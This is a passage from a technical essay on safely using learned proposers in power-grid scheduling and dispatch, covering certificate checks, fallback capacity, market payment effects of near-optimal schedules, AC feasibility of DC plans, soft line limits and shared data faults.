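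Suppose demand in the small system is 210 MW with C off, but A and B can supply only 200 MW. The network predicts 99 MW from A and 51 MW from B. That is 60 MW short, but the units have only 50 MW of spare capacity, so the repair step adds 1.2 times each unit's spare capacity. This puts A at 100.2 MW and B at 109.8 MW, both above their limits. This impossible plan costs $7,494. At a price of $50, the lower bound is 50 × 210 − 100 × 30 = $7,500. The gap is −$6, which is below any positive tolerance, so the program would accept the plan. A separate test of the generator limits would catch this, and a checker should also treat a negative gap as a sign of an error.

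The network may still supply the prices for the gap test. Wan and colleagues allow the checker to use information from the proposer as long as the allowed set stays sound whatever that information is. The checker can safely use a list of suggested actions if it uses the list only to remove actions from the allowed set. A rule that skips the check when the network reports high confidence fails this condition, because a network that always reports 100% confidence would never be checked.

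A learned list of constraints raises the same issue. If the checker reads its limits from that list, the proposer determines which limits are checked. In the earlier example, where the proposer left out the limit on the line from unit C, a checker that used the same list would accept the plan that overloads the line. The checker must therefore check the plan against the full list of constraints, taken from a source the proposer cannot change. Klamkin and colleagues' fallback does this for line limits. It uses a loop like Xavier and colleagues', but starts from an empty list.

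When the proposer fixes on/off decisions, only the cost guarantee is at risk. Restoring it requires either a lower bound on the original problem's optimal cost or evidence that the fixed decisions did no harm. *CASP* (2026) takes the second approach for a general class of optimization problems. Its learned part suggests ways to shrink the problem, each with a certificate, which is data that a verifier can check. The program ignores suggestions that fail the check and can fall back on a conventional algorithm. The answer's cost therefore stays within a fixed factor of the optimum, however poor the predictions are. The method also passed a test with deliberately false certificates.

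*CASP* normally applies suggestions one at a time, checking each against the problem as reduced by the earlier ones. This matters because two suggestions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the small system had two identical copies of unit C, and the cheapest plan used one of them. Switching off either copy would leave the other available, but switching off both would rule out that plan.

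Learned warm starts and search orders do not affect the solver's guarantee. However, if the solver runs out of time, its best plan may be the warm start. The operator should then apply the usual feasibility and gap tests to that plan.

For all five kinds of proposal, the guarantee requires that the learned proposer affect the equipment only through its checked proposals. The guarantee can fail if staff see the raw plan on a control-room screen and act on it before the check finishes. It can also fail if the proposer forecasts the demand used in the check. If it forecasts 130 MW when demand is actually 150 MW, a plan that leaves customers 20 MW short would pass.

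### Average time, worst-case time and the share refused

The theorem limits how often the system breaks its rules, but not how long an answer takes. Let p be the time to make and check a proposal, F the average time the fallback needs, and r the share of proposals that the checker refuses. If refused cases take the fallback as long as other cases, then

average time = p + rF

worst-case time = p_max + F_max

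where p_max and F_max are the longest times each stage can take. The worst case is therefore longer than running the fallback alone.

The average speedup is F/(p + rF), which is always below 1/r. A thousandfold speedup therefore requires the checker to reject fewer than one proposal in a thousand, however fast the network is.

Unit commitment shows why the repair step is so important. According to Pramita and O'Sullivan, the raw predictions in the warm-start method of Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues were feasible in only 31.6% of cases. A program that rejected the infeasible predictions and ran the full solver instead could be at most about 1.5 times as fast as the solver alone. Published running times can leave out the time needed to handle infeasible predictions. Fritz and colleagues found that rounding every prediction to on or off was by far their fastest method, but they calculated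 running times only from feasible cases, and 467 of the 525 schedules were infeasible. If the full solver had to handle those 467 cases, the speedup could not exceed 1.12.

The results of Klamkin and colleagues allow an estimate of how often their program needed the solver. On the 9,241-bus grid, the solver alone took 711.2 seconds for all 240,000 cases, and the networks took 0.64 seconds. Dividing 711.2 by the reported speedup gives the program's total time. Subtracting 0.64 leaves the time spent in the solver. The figures below are for networks trained towards a 1% tolerance:

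| Gap tolerance | Speedup | Total time | Time in the solver | Estimated share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 925 | 0.77 s | 0.13 s | 0.02%, or about 43 cases |
| 0.5% | 64 | 11.1 s | 10.5 s | 1.5%, or about 3,500 cases |

The estimate for 1% is rough. The solver times are for 24 processors in parallel, and a batch can't finish before its slowest case. An average case takes about 0.07 seconds, so one case that took twice as long could account for the whole 0.13 seconds. The estimate for 0.5% is more reliable because 10.5 seconds is far longer than a typical case. If refused cases are harder than average, both shares are too high.

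### Planning for mass refusal

The refusal rate may not be steady. On the 1,354-bus grid, tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.5% almost eliminated the speedup of the networks trained towards 1%, as described earlier. By the same calculation, the share of predictions refused rose from about 0.02% to more than half. A change to the grid, unusual weather or a faulty retraining could also make many predictions bad at once.

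Suppose an operator studies risk by solving 240,000 cases on the 9,241-bus grid every five minutes, with a tolerance of 0.5%. Refusing 1.5% of the plans creates about 250 seconds of solver work, which one processor could just finish in time. Refusing all of them creates about 17,000 seconds, which would take one processor more than four and a half hours. Finishing within five minutes would take nearly 60 processors. Retraining the networks takes 70 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, or 14 of these five-minute periods, and the fallback has to solve the refused cases until then.

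The operator therefore has to have enough fallback capacity for when the checker rejects every proposal, or decide in advance which work to drop. The learned part then saves little on hardware, though it can still reduce energy use and free processors for other jobs most of the time. In an offline planning study, delays may be acceptable, in which case the operator can buy less capacity.

A bad proposer can also cause delay without submitting anything the checker refuses. A network might never return an answer, so the program needs a timer like the one in Sha's sorting example. Learned hints can also slow the solver. In the test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, fixing about a tenth of the on/off decisions at random nearly tripled the solving time. When Fritz and colleagues fixed fewer decisions to make their plans more reliable, some runs took over six minutes. If an operator with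 a 15-minute window spends six minutes finding out that a restricted problem has no feasible plan, nine minutes remain for the fallback.

The fallback's longest running time may be the harder problem. In their tests, the full solver took more than 15 minutes on the hardest cases, so with a 15-minute window it might not finish even if it started immediately. The fallback must then be a method that always finishes in time, such as a simple rule that produces a feasible schedule, which the solver improves until the deadline. The operator also has to accept that the schedule's cost may fall outside the usual tolerance.

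Starting the fallback and the proposer together removes most of the added delay. If the checker accepts the proposal, the program cancels the fallback. Otherwise, the fallback is already running. This uses solver capacity for every case, which is practical for one dispatch every five minutes. For a batch of 240,000 cases, it would use up much of the computing time that the network was meant to save.

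## Controlling which acceptable answer is chosen

A guarantee that holds for every proposer covers only what the specification states. Many plans usually satisfy the specification, and the proposer can influence which of them the operator uses without getting a bad plan past the checker.

The choice between acceptable plans matters in a market because power plants have different owners, who can be paid very different amounts under two plans with nearly the same total cost. If one company owned every plant, the choice would matter little, because acceptable plans have similar total costs.

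Suppose unit C in the three-generator system costs $990 to start instead of $800. At a demand of 150 MW, running A and C costs $4,490, and running A and B costs $4,500. The difference is 0.2%, so a checker with a 1% tolerance and a tight lower bound would accept either plan.

Operators typically set the market price by fixing the on/off choices and calculating the cost of one more megawatt-hour, as Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill explain in *Three-Part Auctions versus Self-Commitment in Day-ahead Electricity Markets*. The extra power would come from C at $30 if A and C are on, or from B at $50 if A and B are on. Every running plant receives the same price, and its surplus is what it earns above the costs stated in its offer. If the price doesn't cover those costs, the operator adds a **make-whole payment**, which consumers fund.

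| | A and C on | A and B on |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $4,490 | $4,500 |
| Price | $30/MWh | $50/MWh |
| A's surplus | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Make-whole payment | $990 to C | None |
| Consumers pay | $5,490 | $7,500 |

The plan with B costs $10 more to run, but consumers pay $2,010 more. The other $2,000 goes to the owner of unit A, which produces 100 MW in both plans.

### How a proposal can affect the choice

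The simplest case is a tie. Suppose C is off and the system has two identical copies of unit B. Every split of the remaining 50 MW between them has the same, lowest cost, so a cost check accepts all of them. If each owner's offer includes $5/MWh of profit, the proposer decides how the owners split the $250 profit.

Solvers break ties too, and not always evenly. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a school with three places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only enrol together. The school can fill its places with the twins and one other applicant, or with the three others. With default settings, Gurobi and CPLEX always chose the three others, whatever the order of the variables, although a lottery could have given every child a 60% chance of a place.

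In unit commitment, the stopping tolerance creates many more acceptable answers than exact ties do. Suppose a solver may stop at a gap of 5%, as Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi allowed for their reference schedules. With C's new start cost, the linear relaxation of the small system gives a lower bound of $4,325. Both plans are within 5% of that bound, so a solver that receives either one as a warm start can return it immediately. Operators use tighter tolerances, but on much larger totals. For a day that costs $8 million, a tolerance of 0.1% allows $8,000 of extra cost, and many different schedules can fit within that margin. A learned search order can also affect which of these schedules the solver finds first. In the small system, a proposer that fixes C off leaves only the plan with A and B.

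In AC optimal power flow, the starting point can affect which solution the solver reaches, even if it runs to completion. For example, a generator that holds its voltage at 1 might supply a load of 0.4 through a lossless line with a reactance of 1, all in the field's standard units. If the load draws no reactive power, its voltage is cos θ and it receives power of ½ sin 2θ, where θ is the phase difference along the line. The load receives 0.4 at angles of about 27° and 63°, where its voltage is about 0.89 and 0.45 respectively. A local search that starts near one of these states cannot move gradually to the other, because no state between them delivers 0.4.

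Voltage limits would exclude the lower state in this example. On larger networks, several local optima can satisfy every limit, and the warm start can determine which one the solver returns. A checker can use a relaxed lower bound to reject a local optimum that costs far too much, but not one that costs slightly more than another. Average cost figures would not show a switch between such optima either, because plans can favour different plants even when the average cost gap is very small. The effect on payments is limited for now, because operators use the DC model for five-minute dispatch.

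A proposer that supplies only warm starts or a search order affects the running time but not the plan, provided that the problem has a single best answer and the solver runs until it proves that answer optimal. Both conditions are practical to meet in DC dispatch, where solvers finish quickly and a small quadratic term in the cost removes ties. In unit commitment, the solver usually reaches its tolerance or time limit before it proves optimality.

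Even when the cheapest plan is unique, more than one price can be consistent with it. If demand is exactly 100 MW and A and B are on, A supplies all of it. One megawatt-hour less would save $20 and one more would cost $50, so any price from $20 to $50 is consistent with the plan. The operator shouldn't pay plants using prices that a neural network proposed for the gap test, because many prices can pass that test. With C off and demand at 150 MW, any price from $49.11 to $50.89 certifies the cheapest plan to within 1%, and A's surplus varies by $178 across that range.

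### Payments under nearly equal schedules

*Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Johnson, Oren and Svoboda, 1997) first identified the problem, in a study that involved no learned model. The study covered 17 generators and used load data from the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Its software used Lagrangian relaxation, which searches for prices at which the plants would choose a workable schedule themselves, and then repairs the result. The resulting schedules had almost the same total cost but quite different payoffs for individual plants. A companion paper, *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Oren, Svoboda and Johnson, 1997), reports that plants that often set the market price were especially badly affected.

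Branch-and-bound solvers later made the gaps much smaller, and some people expected this to solve the problem. In 2008, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren tested this in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, using one day's offers from 276 generating units in New England. They first produced eleven schedules by Lagrangian relaxation, all within 1.82% of the lowest cost. Without make-whole payments, between 109 and 141 units earned a different surplus than under the optimal schedule. In one evening hour, the price under all eleven schedules was more than $45/MWh above the price under the optimal schedule.

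Make-whole payments reduced these shifts, because a plant that would have run at a loss now breaks even whether it runs or not. In most of the eleven schedules, the average change in a unit's surplus for the day fell from about $1,300–$1,700 to $850–$970. The largest change, nearly $27,000 in many of the schedules, stayed the same because it was a gain, and make-whole payments only prevent losses.

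They then used branch-and-bound on a fuller version of the problem, with demand bids, several kinds of reserve and a DC network. The solver found 38 successively better schedules before it reached the optimum. The table shows five of them, with make-whole payments included:

| Schedule | Optimality gap | Average change in surplus | Largest change in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2% | $0.44/MWh | $3.07/MWh |
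| 17th | 0.13% | $0.04/MWh | $0.32/MWh |
| 20th | 0.06% | $0.20/MWh | $5.61/MWh |
| 34th | 0.001% | $0.26/MWh | $1.08/MWh |
| 38th | 0.0000008% | $0.01/MWh | $0.07/MWh |

The 34th schedule was more than a hundred times closer to the optimum than the 17th, but its average change in surplus was over six times larger.

The small system shows why this can happen. If C's start cost rises from $990 to $999, the plans differ in cost by $1 instead of $10. The price is still $30 in one plan and $50 in the other, so A's surplus differs by the same $2,000. The price depends on which unit would supply the next megawatt-hour, and that unit can differ between two plans however close their total costs are. At a start cost of $1,000 the plans tie, so even a proven gap of zero would not determine what A earns.

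Sioshansi and Tignor, in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, found that these shifts did not cancel out over a simulated year of New England operation with make-whole payments. One reason was that each day's winners were not random, since a plant that is on today is more likely to be on tomorrow. The simulations differed only in the gap at which the solver could stop. One plant earned $7.3 million with a gap of 1%, $13.9 million with 0.01%, $9.2 million with 0.0001%, and $8.1 million under the optimal schedules.

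A single hour could account for much of a plant's loss. Another plant produced nearly the same amount on one September day under two sets of schedules but earned $234,000 less under one, mainly because the price in one hour was $60 instead of $502. Flexible plants that run mainly at peak times had the most variable surpluses for their size and type. Prices varied most in Connecticut, where congested lines limited imports. Sioshansi and Tignor reused one day's offers for the whole year, so they present the results as an illustration rather than an estimate of what real plants earned.

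### Pricing rules that limit the redistribution

The size of these shifts depends on how the operator sets prices. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs point out in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* that the earlier studies all used the usual rule, which fixes the on/off choices before calculating prices. The operator can instead take prices from a relaxation of the problem in which units can be partly on. Those prices do not depend on which schedule the operator chose.

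In the small system, the relaxation gives a price of $46.50, at which C would exactly recover its $990 start cost by running at full output. Unit A now earns $2,650 under either plan. C needs a make-whole payment of $165 if it runs, and B needs $175 if it runs instead. Consumers pay $7,140 if C runs and $7,150 if B runs, so the choice of plan now changes their total payment only by the $10 difference in production cost.

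Eldridge and colleagues define the redistribution as the sum of the absolute changes in every plant's profit and in what consumers gain or lose. In the small system, it is $4,010 under the usual rule and $10 under the relaxed price. They prove a general limit on it for any price λ that is the same under both schedules. With a single demand constraint, the argument runs as follows:

1. At price λ, each plant has a best profit, which it would earn if it could choose its own schedule. The lower bound L(λ) from the earlier section on certificates equals λ times demand, minus the sum of these best profits.
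2. Before side payments, the plants' actual profits under a schedule that costs z add up to λ times demand, minus z. Together they therefore fall short of their best profits by z − L(λ).
3. A side payment covers some part of a plant's shortfall, from none to all of it. The plant's final profit therefore lies between its best profit and its best profit minus the shortfall. The best profit is the same under both schedules, so the plant's profit cannot change by more than its two shortfalls added together.
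4. Consumers pay λ times demand plus the side payments. Only the side payments can change, and they cannot change by more than the sum of all the shortfalls under the two schedules.

Let z_s be the cost of the chosen schedule and z* the lowest possible cost. Adding the limits for plants and consumers gives

redistribution ≤ 2[(z_s − L(λ)) + (z* − L(λ))] = 2(z_s − z*) + 4(z* − L(λ))

For the small system, this limit is 2 × 10 + 4 × 165 = $680. An operator who doesn't know the lowest possible cost can calculate a slightly looser limit from the solver's lower bound and the cost of the relaxation. Under the usual rule, the price can change with the schedule, so the third step fails. For that rule, Eldridge and colleagues could not find a limit that an operator could calculate without first finding the optimal schedule.

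They tested four pricing rules on a 96-generator system and on cases from PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, with about 1,000 generators. They saved 235 schedules that the solver found on the way to its final answers, all within a tolerance of 0.1%. The table gives the average redistribution as a share of system cost:

| Pricing rule | 96 generators | PJM cases |
|---|---|---|
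| On/off choices fixed (the usual rule) | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Only the units in the schedule can be partly on | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Any unit can be partly on, loose relaxation | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| Any unit can be partly on, tight relaxation | 0.12% | 0.01% |

With the tight relaxation, the redistribution never exceeded about a tenth of the proven limit. The loose version did worse on the smaller system because its lower bound was about 30% below the schedules' cost, compared with 0.28% for the tight one. A tight relaxation requires careful modelling of rules such as ramping and minimum running times.

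Stable prices can also mean higher payments by consumers. In the small system, the relaxed price removes the reward for steering the solver towards B, but consumers pay over $7,100 under either plan, compared with $5,490 under the cheaper plan with the usual rule. This doesn't seem typical, since consumers' energy payments in the PJM cases averaged 1.76 times system cost under both the usual rule and the tight relaxation. Under the relaxed price, the proposer can still influence which plants run, and therefore where fuel is burned.

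Operators had not generally adopted such prices around 2018, when Eldridge and colleagues described the usual rule as standard practice. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, let units outside the schedule affect prices only in narrow circumstances. Eldridge and colleagues also say that no pricing rule is agreed to be best on every criterion, so a designer who adds a learned proposer probably cannot count on market prices to limit the proposer's influence.

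### When a learned model favours the same plants

The payment studies show that ordinary solver settings affect who earns what, even without machine learning. A learned proposer could make the effect more consistent. Suppose the small system faces the same choice in 1,000 hours. A model that always steers the solver to A and B, instead of A and C, raises production costs by $10,000 in total and A's surplus by $2 million. Every plan passes a 1% gap test, and testing each plan separately would not reveal the pattern.

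A model that imitates past schedules can favour some acceptable answers without anyone intending it, because it can learn the old solver's way of breaking ties or a past operator's habits. Xavier and colleagues tested warm-starting the solver with the optimal schedules from the 5 or 15 most similar training cases. If those schedules usually used the same one of two nearly equal plants, the warm starts would favour that plant again. Retraining on schedules that the model helped to produce could then reinforce the preference.

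The training method can also create a bias that the data do not contain. Pramita and O'Sullivan trained schedulers from scratch by trial and error, and the schedulers kept 25 to 30 units on when the optimal schedules needed about 13. Spare units protected the schedulers from the random changes they tried during training, which could switch off a needed unit and bring a heavy penalty. A model that had used few units began to use more when Pramita and O'Sullivan retrained it with more randomness. Replacing the training reward with the solver's own cost function did not remove the bias.

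A cost check would catch that bias, because the schedules cost at least 39% more than the optimum. It would miss a preference between plants that keeps the cost within tolerance. No study found so far measures whether a learned proposer consistently favours particular plants or regions. Pramita and O'Sullivan compare learned, rule-based and ordinary starts by cost and solving time, but not by who is paid. The payment studies do not involve learned models.

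Johnson and colleagues worried that owners might misstate their costs or operating limits to exploit the solver's choices. Owners have a similar incentive if they can work out which offers a learned model tends to select. They can also avoid the solver's choice by committing their own plants in advance. *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018) reports that these self-committed offers made up about 41% of the total in PJM's day-ahead market, though many owners may commit their own plants because the market software models them poorly.

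### Taking the choice away from the proposer

When several plans tie for cheapest, the operator can publish a rule for choosing one. A fixed order of preference would remove the proposer's influence but would favour the same plants every day, as the solvers did with the single children. Demeulemeester and colleagues propose lotteries instead. One of their methods puts the participants in random order and uses that order to select among the optimal answers, which takes about as long as finding one optimal answer. The operator should draw the order after the proposer has submitted its hints, so that the hints cannot depend on it.

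The methods also extend to answers that cost slightly more than the optimum, which matters more for unit commitment. The selection rule has to cover all the answers within the tolerance. If the solver stops at the first acceptable schedule, the warm start determines the choice and the lottery has no effect.

The operator can also use a second objective. It first finds the lowest cost, or a good bound on it, and then looks for the plan that does best on a second published measure while staying within the cost tolerance. With two identical copies of unit B, minimizing the sum of their squared outputs gives each 25 MW. Defourny and Moazeni include equal access to the network as an objective for cases where congestion lets only some of many identical small resources take part. *Fairness in Robust Unit Commitment Problem Considering Suppression of Renewable Energy* (Toyoshima, Poirion and colleagues,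 2026) adds fairness to unit commitment itself. The second search may also run out of time. The proposer then keeps some influence, but the solver can report how far the plan might be from the best on the second measure.

Neither remedy shows whether a model already in use favours particular plants. To check, the operator can solve the same cases again without the learned hints and compare each plant's surplus with and without them. These runs are not urgent, so they can take place overnight. They should use the same tolerance and time limit, and several random seeds, because a solver also favours some acceptable answers over others when it has no hints.

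Finding a modest bias takes many cases. Suppose a neutral start leads to A and B in half of all cases and the learned start does so in 60%. A's surplus then rises by $200 on average, but the difference between two runs of the same case has a standard deviation of about $1,400. If the runs are independent, the average shift reaches two standard errors after about 200 cases. In a market with 276 plants, about 13 would pass that threshold by chance even if the model had no bias. The operator therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second set of cases to confirm the result.

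Such records could also matter in a dispute. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that an owner who would have earned more under a cheaper schedule could call the operator's choice arbitrary. As of 2018, nobody had made that argument in legal proceedings, possibly because owners did not know what they would have earned under the optimal schedule. An operator who runs neutral comparisons would have an estimate of those earnings for every plant and would have to decide whether to publish it.

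## Finding the errors that the check cannot see

A plan can pass every test described so far and still overload a real line. The checker uses a model of the grid and data about its current state. If either is wrong, the verdict is correct for the modeled grid but may not hold for the real one. Repeating the check more carefully can't reveal such an error, because finding it requires information that the check did not use.

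### DC plans under AC physics

Markets dispatch with the DC model, so an accepted proposal has usually passed only a DC check. Baker proved in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) that the feasible sets of the usual DC and AC problems do not overlap, even if the operator adjusts the DC outputs to allow for losses. The main reason is that real lines lose power as heat.

The theorem doesn't show how much this matters. An operator can keep the DC plan's generator outputs and use a power flow program to compute the voltages and flows, with one or more generators covering the losses. The result satisfies the AC equations but may break limits. Van Boven and Baker (2025), in *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow*, did this for 10,000 demand patterns on each of three test grids. Only 4.5% of the results on the 14-bus grid kept voltages and reactive power within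 their limits, and none did on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids. Changing the generators' voltage settings raised the share to 54% on the 14-bus grid and 72.5% on the 57-bus grid, but not above zero on the 300-bus grid. These figures don't count line overloads.

*Towards AC Feasibility of DCOPF Dispatch* (Boateng, Bent and colleagues, 2025) counted overloads on a 13,659-bus grid. The basic calculation gave 68 overloaded lines, the worst by 55%, and 1,215 violations of reactive power limits. It also pushed one generator about 4,300 MW past its limit, because it makes a single unit cover all the losses. Sharing the losses among generators with spare capacity and enforcing the reactive limits removed every violation. Much of the apparent damage therefore came from a crude correction to the DC plan, not from the plan itself.

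The better calculation took 7,170 seconds, though, while solving the AC optimization problem directly took 127. It also still left 24 lines overloaded when the DC plan came from a model with a linear estimate of losses, which should be more accurate.

Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, estimated the smallest correction that would work. They ranked the generators by how much adjusting each one helps, then allowed more and more of them to change until the AC problem had a solution that served all demand. The table gives averages over a public collection of test grids, with the extra cost measured relative to a local AC solver's plan.

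| Source of the original plan | Capacity of the generators that had to move | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| DC model | 15.6% | 1.10% |
| Second-order cone relaxation of the AC model | 17.2% | 0.68% |
| Quadratic convex relaxation of the AC model | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| AC model, solved to a loose tolerance | 6.1% | 0.42% |

The capacity column counts a generator's full capacity even if the generator is adjusted only slightly. A better ranking might lead to smaller corrections. But the method sets every voltage optimally, which operators may not be able to do.

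An extra cost of 1.10% is eleven times a typical gap tolerance of 0.1%. A valid certified gap on the DC problem can therefore be a poor measure of how close the final dispatch is to the best AC plan. This is true whether the DC plan comes from the solver or a neural network, so comparing their plans will not reveal it.

A low cost does not show that a plan meets the AC limits. In *Optimally Linearizing Power Flow Equations for Improved Power System Dispatch* (2025), ordinary DC plans for a 39-bus grid cost on average 0.03% less than the AC optimum, and the cheaper plans were cheaper because they broke generator and line limits. A quick test is to compare a plan's cost with a valid lower bound for the AC problem, since any plan that costs less than the bound must break an AC limit. A plan can pass this test and still break a limit, so the operator should also run the AC power flow check described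 earlier on each accepted plan. The basic calculation took Van Boven and Baker 14 milliseconds on the 300-bus grid.

The operator should also run the AC check before making decisions that are slow to reverse. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) finds that using the DC model to choose which lines to switch on can produce layouts with no feasible AC solution. Adjusting generator outputs afterwards cannot fix such a layout.

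### How much overload a soft limit allows

Even within the model, some limits are not strict. Many dispatch models let a plan overload a line at a penalty, here M dollars per megawatt. The gap test includes this penalty in the plan's total cost, so a plan that overloads a line can still pass.

To see how much, suppose the on/off choices are fixed, the problem is linear, and at least one plan has no overload. Let z₀ be the cost of the cheapest such plan. Each line limit has a **shadow price**, the rate at which extra capacity on that line would reduce z₀. Let s be the largest of these prices, and consider a plan whose overloads add up to E megawatts.

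1. Without the penalty, this plan would be feasible on a grid with E megawatts of extra line capacity. The dual prices that prove the bound z₀ still give a valid bound for that grid, and each extra megawatt lowers it by at most s. The plan's production cost is therefore at least z₀ − sE.
2. With the penalty, its cost is at least z₀ + (M − s)E.
3. The checker accepts the plan only if its cost is at most g dollars above a lower bound for the problem with penalties. That bound cannot exceed z₀, because the cheapest plan with no overload is still allowed and pays no penalty. An accepted plan therefore costs at most z₀ + g.

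If M is greater than s, it follows that

E ≤ g / (M − s)

A 1% tolerance on a dispatch that costs $1 million gives g = $10,000. Suppose the largest shadow price is $500. With a penalty of $150,000 per megawatt, accepted plans can have at most 0.07 MW of overload in total. With a penalty of $1,000, they can have up to 20 MW, possibly all on one line.

If M is less than s, even the optimal plan may overload a line. In the version of the small system where the line from unit C can carry 45 MW, each extra megawatt from C replaces one from B and saves $20. At a penalty of $15 per megawatt, the solver's plan would put 50 MW on the line, 5 MW over its limit. The overload would add $75 in penalties but save $100, and the solver would report a zero gap.

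Unit commitment needs more care because shadow prices leave out start costs. If 1 MW of overload avoids an $800 start, overloading is cheaper than starting the unit at any penalty below about $800, even if the shadow price with that unit already on is only $20.

*Optimally Linearizing Power Flow Equations for Improved Power System Dispatch* shows the same trade-off under AC physics. Training adjusts the DC model's coefficients to reduce the sum of cost and a weighted penalty for AC violations. The resulting plans cost 0.21% less than the AC optimum at a penalty weight of 1 and 0.37% more at a weight of 100. The line overloads disappeared at a weight of 1,000, where the plans cost 0.55% more than the optimum.

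A checker can expose the problem by reporting overloads in megawatts, separately from cost, and rejecting any plan whose overloads exceed a stated cap, regardless of its gap.

### When two situations look alike

The data are uncertain too. Demand figures are forecasts, and a program called a state estimator infers the grid's voltages from incomplete and noisy meter readings. A checker can allow for a range of possible states, but the range may include states that require different plans.

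Suppose the line from unit C can carry 50 MW in a windy hour, because wind cools it, but only 45 MW in a still one. The plan with 100 MW from A and 50 MW from C is then safe only when it is windy. The operator has no wind sensor on the line and relies on a distant weather station. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on every possible checker in this position:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the checker's permitted risk of allowing the plan in a still hour, and β is the chance that it refuses the plan in a windy one. The third term, δ, measures how much the distribution of readings differs between the two situations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

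The checker's decision depends only on the readings, so its chance of accepting the plan can differ between a still hour and a windy one by at most δ. That chance is at most α in a still hour, so it is at most α + δ in a windy one. The checker therefore rejects the safe plan with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

With a permitted risk of 1% and δ = 0.1, the checker must refuse the plan in at least 89% of windy hours. The line's capacity differs by 5 MW between windy and still hours, but δ measures how well the readings distinguish them. At δ = 0.1, someone guessing from the readings whether an hour is windy or still, when both are equally likely, would be right at most 55% of the time. A faster computer or a learned classifier can't improve on this limit, because the readings don't contain enough information to tell the hours apart more reliably.

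Wan and colleagues describe three ways to operate safely without settling the question. The operator can choose a plan that works in both situations, such as 100 MW from A, 5 MW from B and 45 MW from C, which costs $100 more. An engineering study might rule out the dangerous situation in advance. Otherwise, the fallback takes over, and it must be safe in both situations.

Better measurements, such as those from a wind sensor on the line, would also help by raising δ. More readings from the same weather station help less. If the noise is normally distributed, the upper limit they place on δ grows only with the square root of the number of readings. No number of readings is enough if they have the same distribution in both situations.

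Forecast errors at least become visible afterwards. The operator can store the inputs to each check, rerun it later with metered demand, and count the plans that passed with the forecast but would have failed with the actual demand. It should count them separately for different kinds of weather, because if heatwaves make up 4% of hours, a forecast range could miss demand in every heatwave hour and still cover it in 96% of all hours.

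### One faulty feed for the whole system

The proposer, the checker and the fallback often read the same database. Suppose the database lists the limit of the line from C as 50 MW when the true limit is 45 MW. The neural network proposes 50 MW from C, the checker accepts, and the fallback solver, starting from scratch, returns the same plan. Their agreement is no evidence that the limit is correct, because all three used the same entry. If the checker had its own source, and each source were wrong 1% of the time independently, both would be wrong in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 1% for a shared source.

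Physical laws can reveal some data errors. In the small system, which has no losses, total output must equal demand. If the meters show 100 MW from A, 50 MW from C and 140 MW of demand, at least one reading is wrong. But if a shared fault also makes C's meter read 40 MW, the readings balance and the error goes undetected.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines how many readings a monitor needs in a mobile phone network when an attacker controls q of the measurement channels. Without measurement noise, the monitor can keep its guarantee only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the remaining channels still determine whether the system is safe.

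The simplest case shows where the 2 comes from. If two meters on one line read 45 and 50 MW, one is wrong, but we can't tell which. With three meters, the two correct ones agree, which identifies the faulty one. More generally, two explanations of the readings can each attribute the errors to a different set of q channels, and only the channels outside both sets can show which explanation is right.

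Trusted channels can help a monitor tolerate more corrupt ones. In Al-Eryani's example network, three counters that the attacker could not influence raised the number of corrupt channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. A monitor that reads only messages from the agents it supervises can't tolerate any. These numbers don't carry over to grids, but the reasoning does, for accidental faults as well as attacks. An engineer should count the meters that can fail together, because three meters that report through one gateway offer no protection if the gateway fails.

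The checker therefore needs some data that arrive by a separate route. For example, it could compare the line limits in the market database with those in the engineering records and raise an alarm when they differ. Engineers can test this comparison by putting a known error into a copy of the feed. If no alarm follows, the arrangement does not protect against that error.

### Learned models inside the checker

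If a designer speeds up the checker with a neural network, for example one that replaces the AC power flow calculation, that network becomes part of the trusted base, and engineers have to reassess it every time they retrain it. Its errors may also cluster in congested hours, as they did in the 118-bus test described earlier, so the checker would be least reliable when the limits matter most.

A learned model is safe in some roles because a mistake there only wastes time or money. These roles include refusing plans, choosing which line failures to test first, and supplying prices for a bound that the checker then verifies.

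If a learned model can accept plans, the operator should recompute a random sample of the accepted ones with the full AC equations. If 300 sampled plans are all sound, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted plans are bad, because if 1% were bad, a sample of that size would contain no bad plans only about 5% of the time. The operator should also sample extra plans from congested hours and analyse them separately. The result applies only to the proposer in use at the time, because a retrained proposer may submit more of the plans that the learned check wrongly accepts.

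### Training the proposer to pass the check

Engineers might train the proposer on the checker's results, rewarding plans that pass and cost little. This teaches the proposer to make better plans if the specification is complete, but if the specification omits a requirement, training favours plans that violate that requirement whenever doing so lowers the cost.

Suppose the specification omits the 45 MW limit on the line from C. The plan that overloads the line costs $4,300 and the safe plan costs $4,400, so training favors the overload. A network that imitates old schedules might respect the limit most of the time because past operators did, but training on the check pushes a network to exceed the limit in every hour when doing so is cheaper. The proposer-independent guarantee still holds, because it covers only the written specification.

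Chen and colleagues train their network in a related way. The training loss is the distance between the network's plan and the nearby plan that their AC optimization step returns, so a constraint missing from that step has no influence on training. The step includes the AC limits of the grid as it stands, but does not require the plan to remain feasible if a line is lost.

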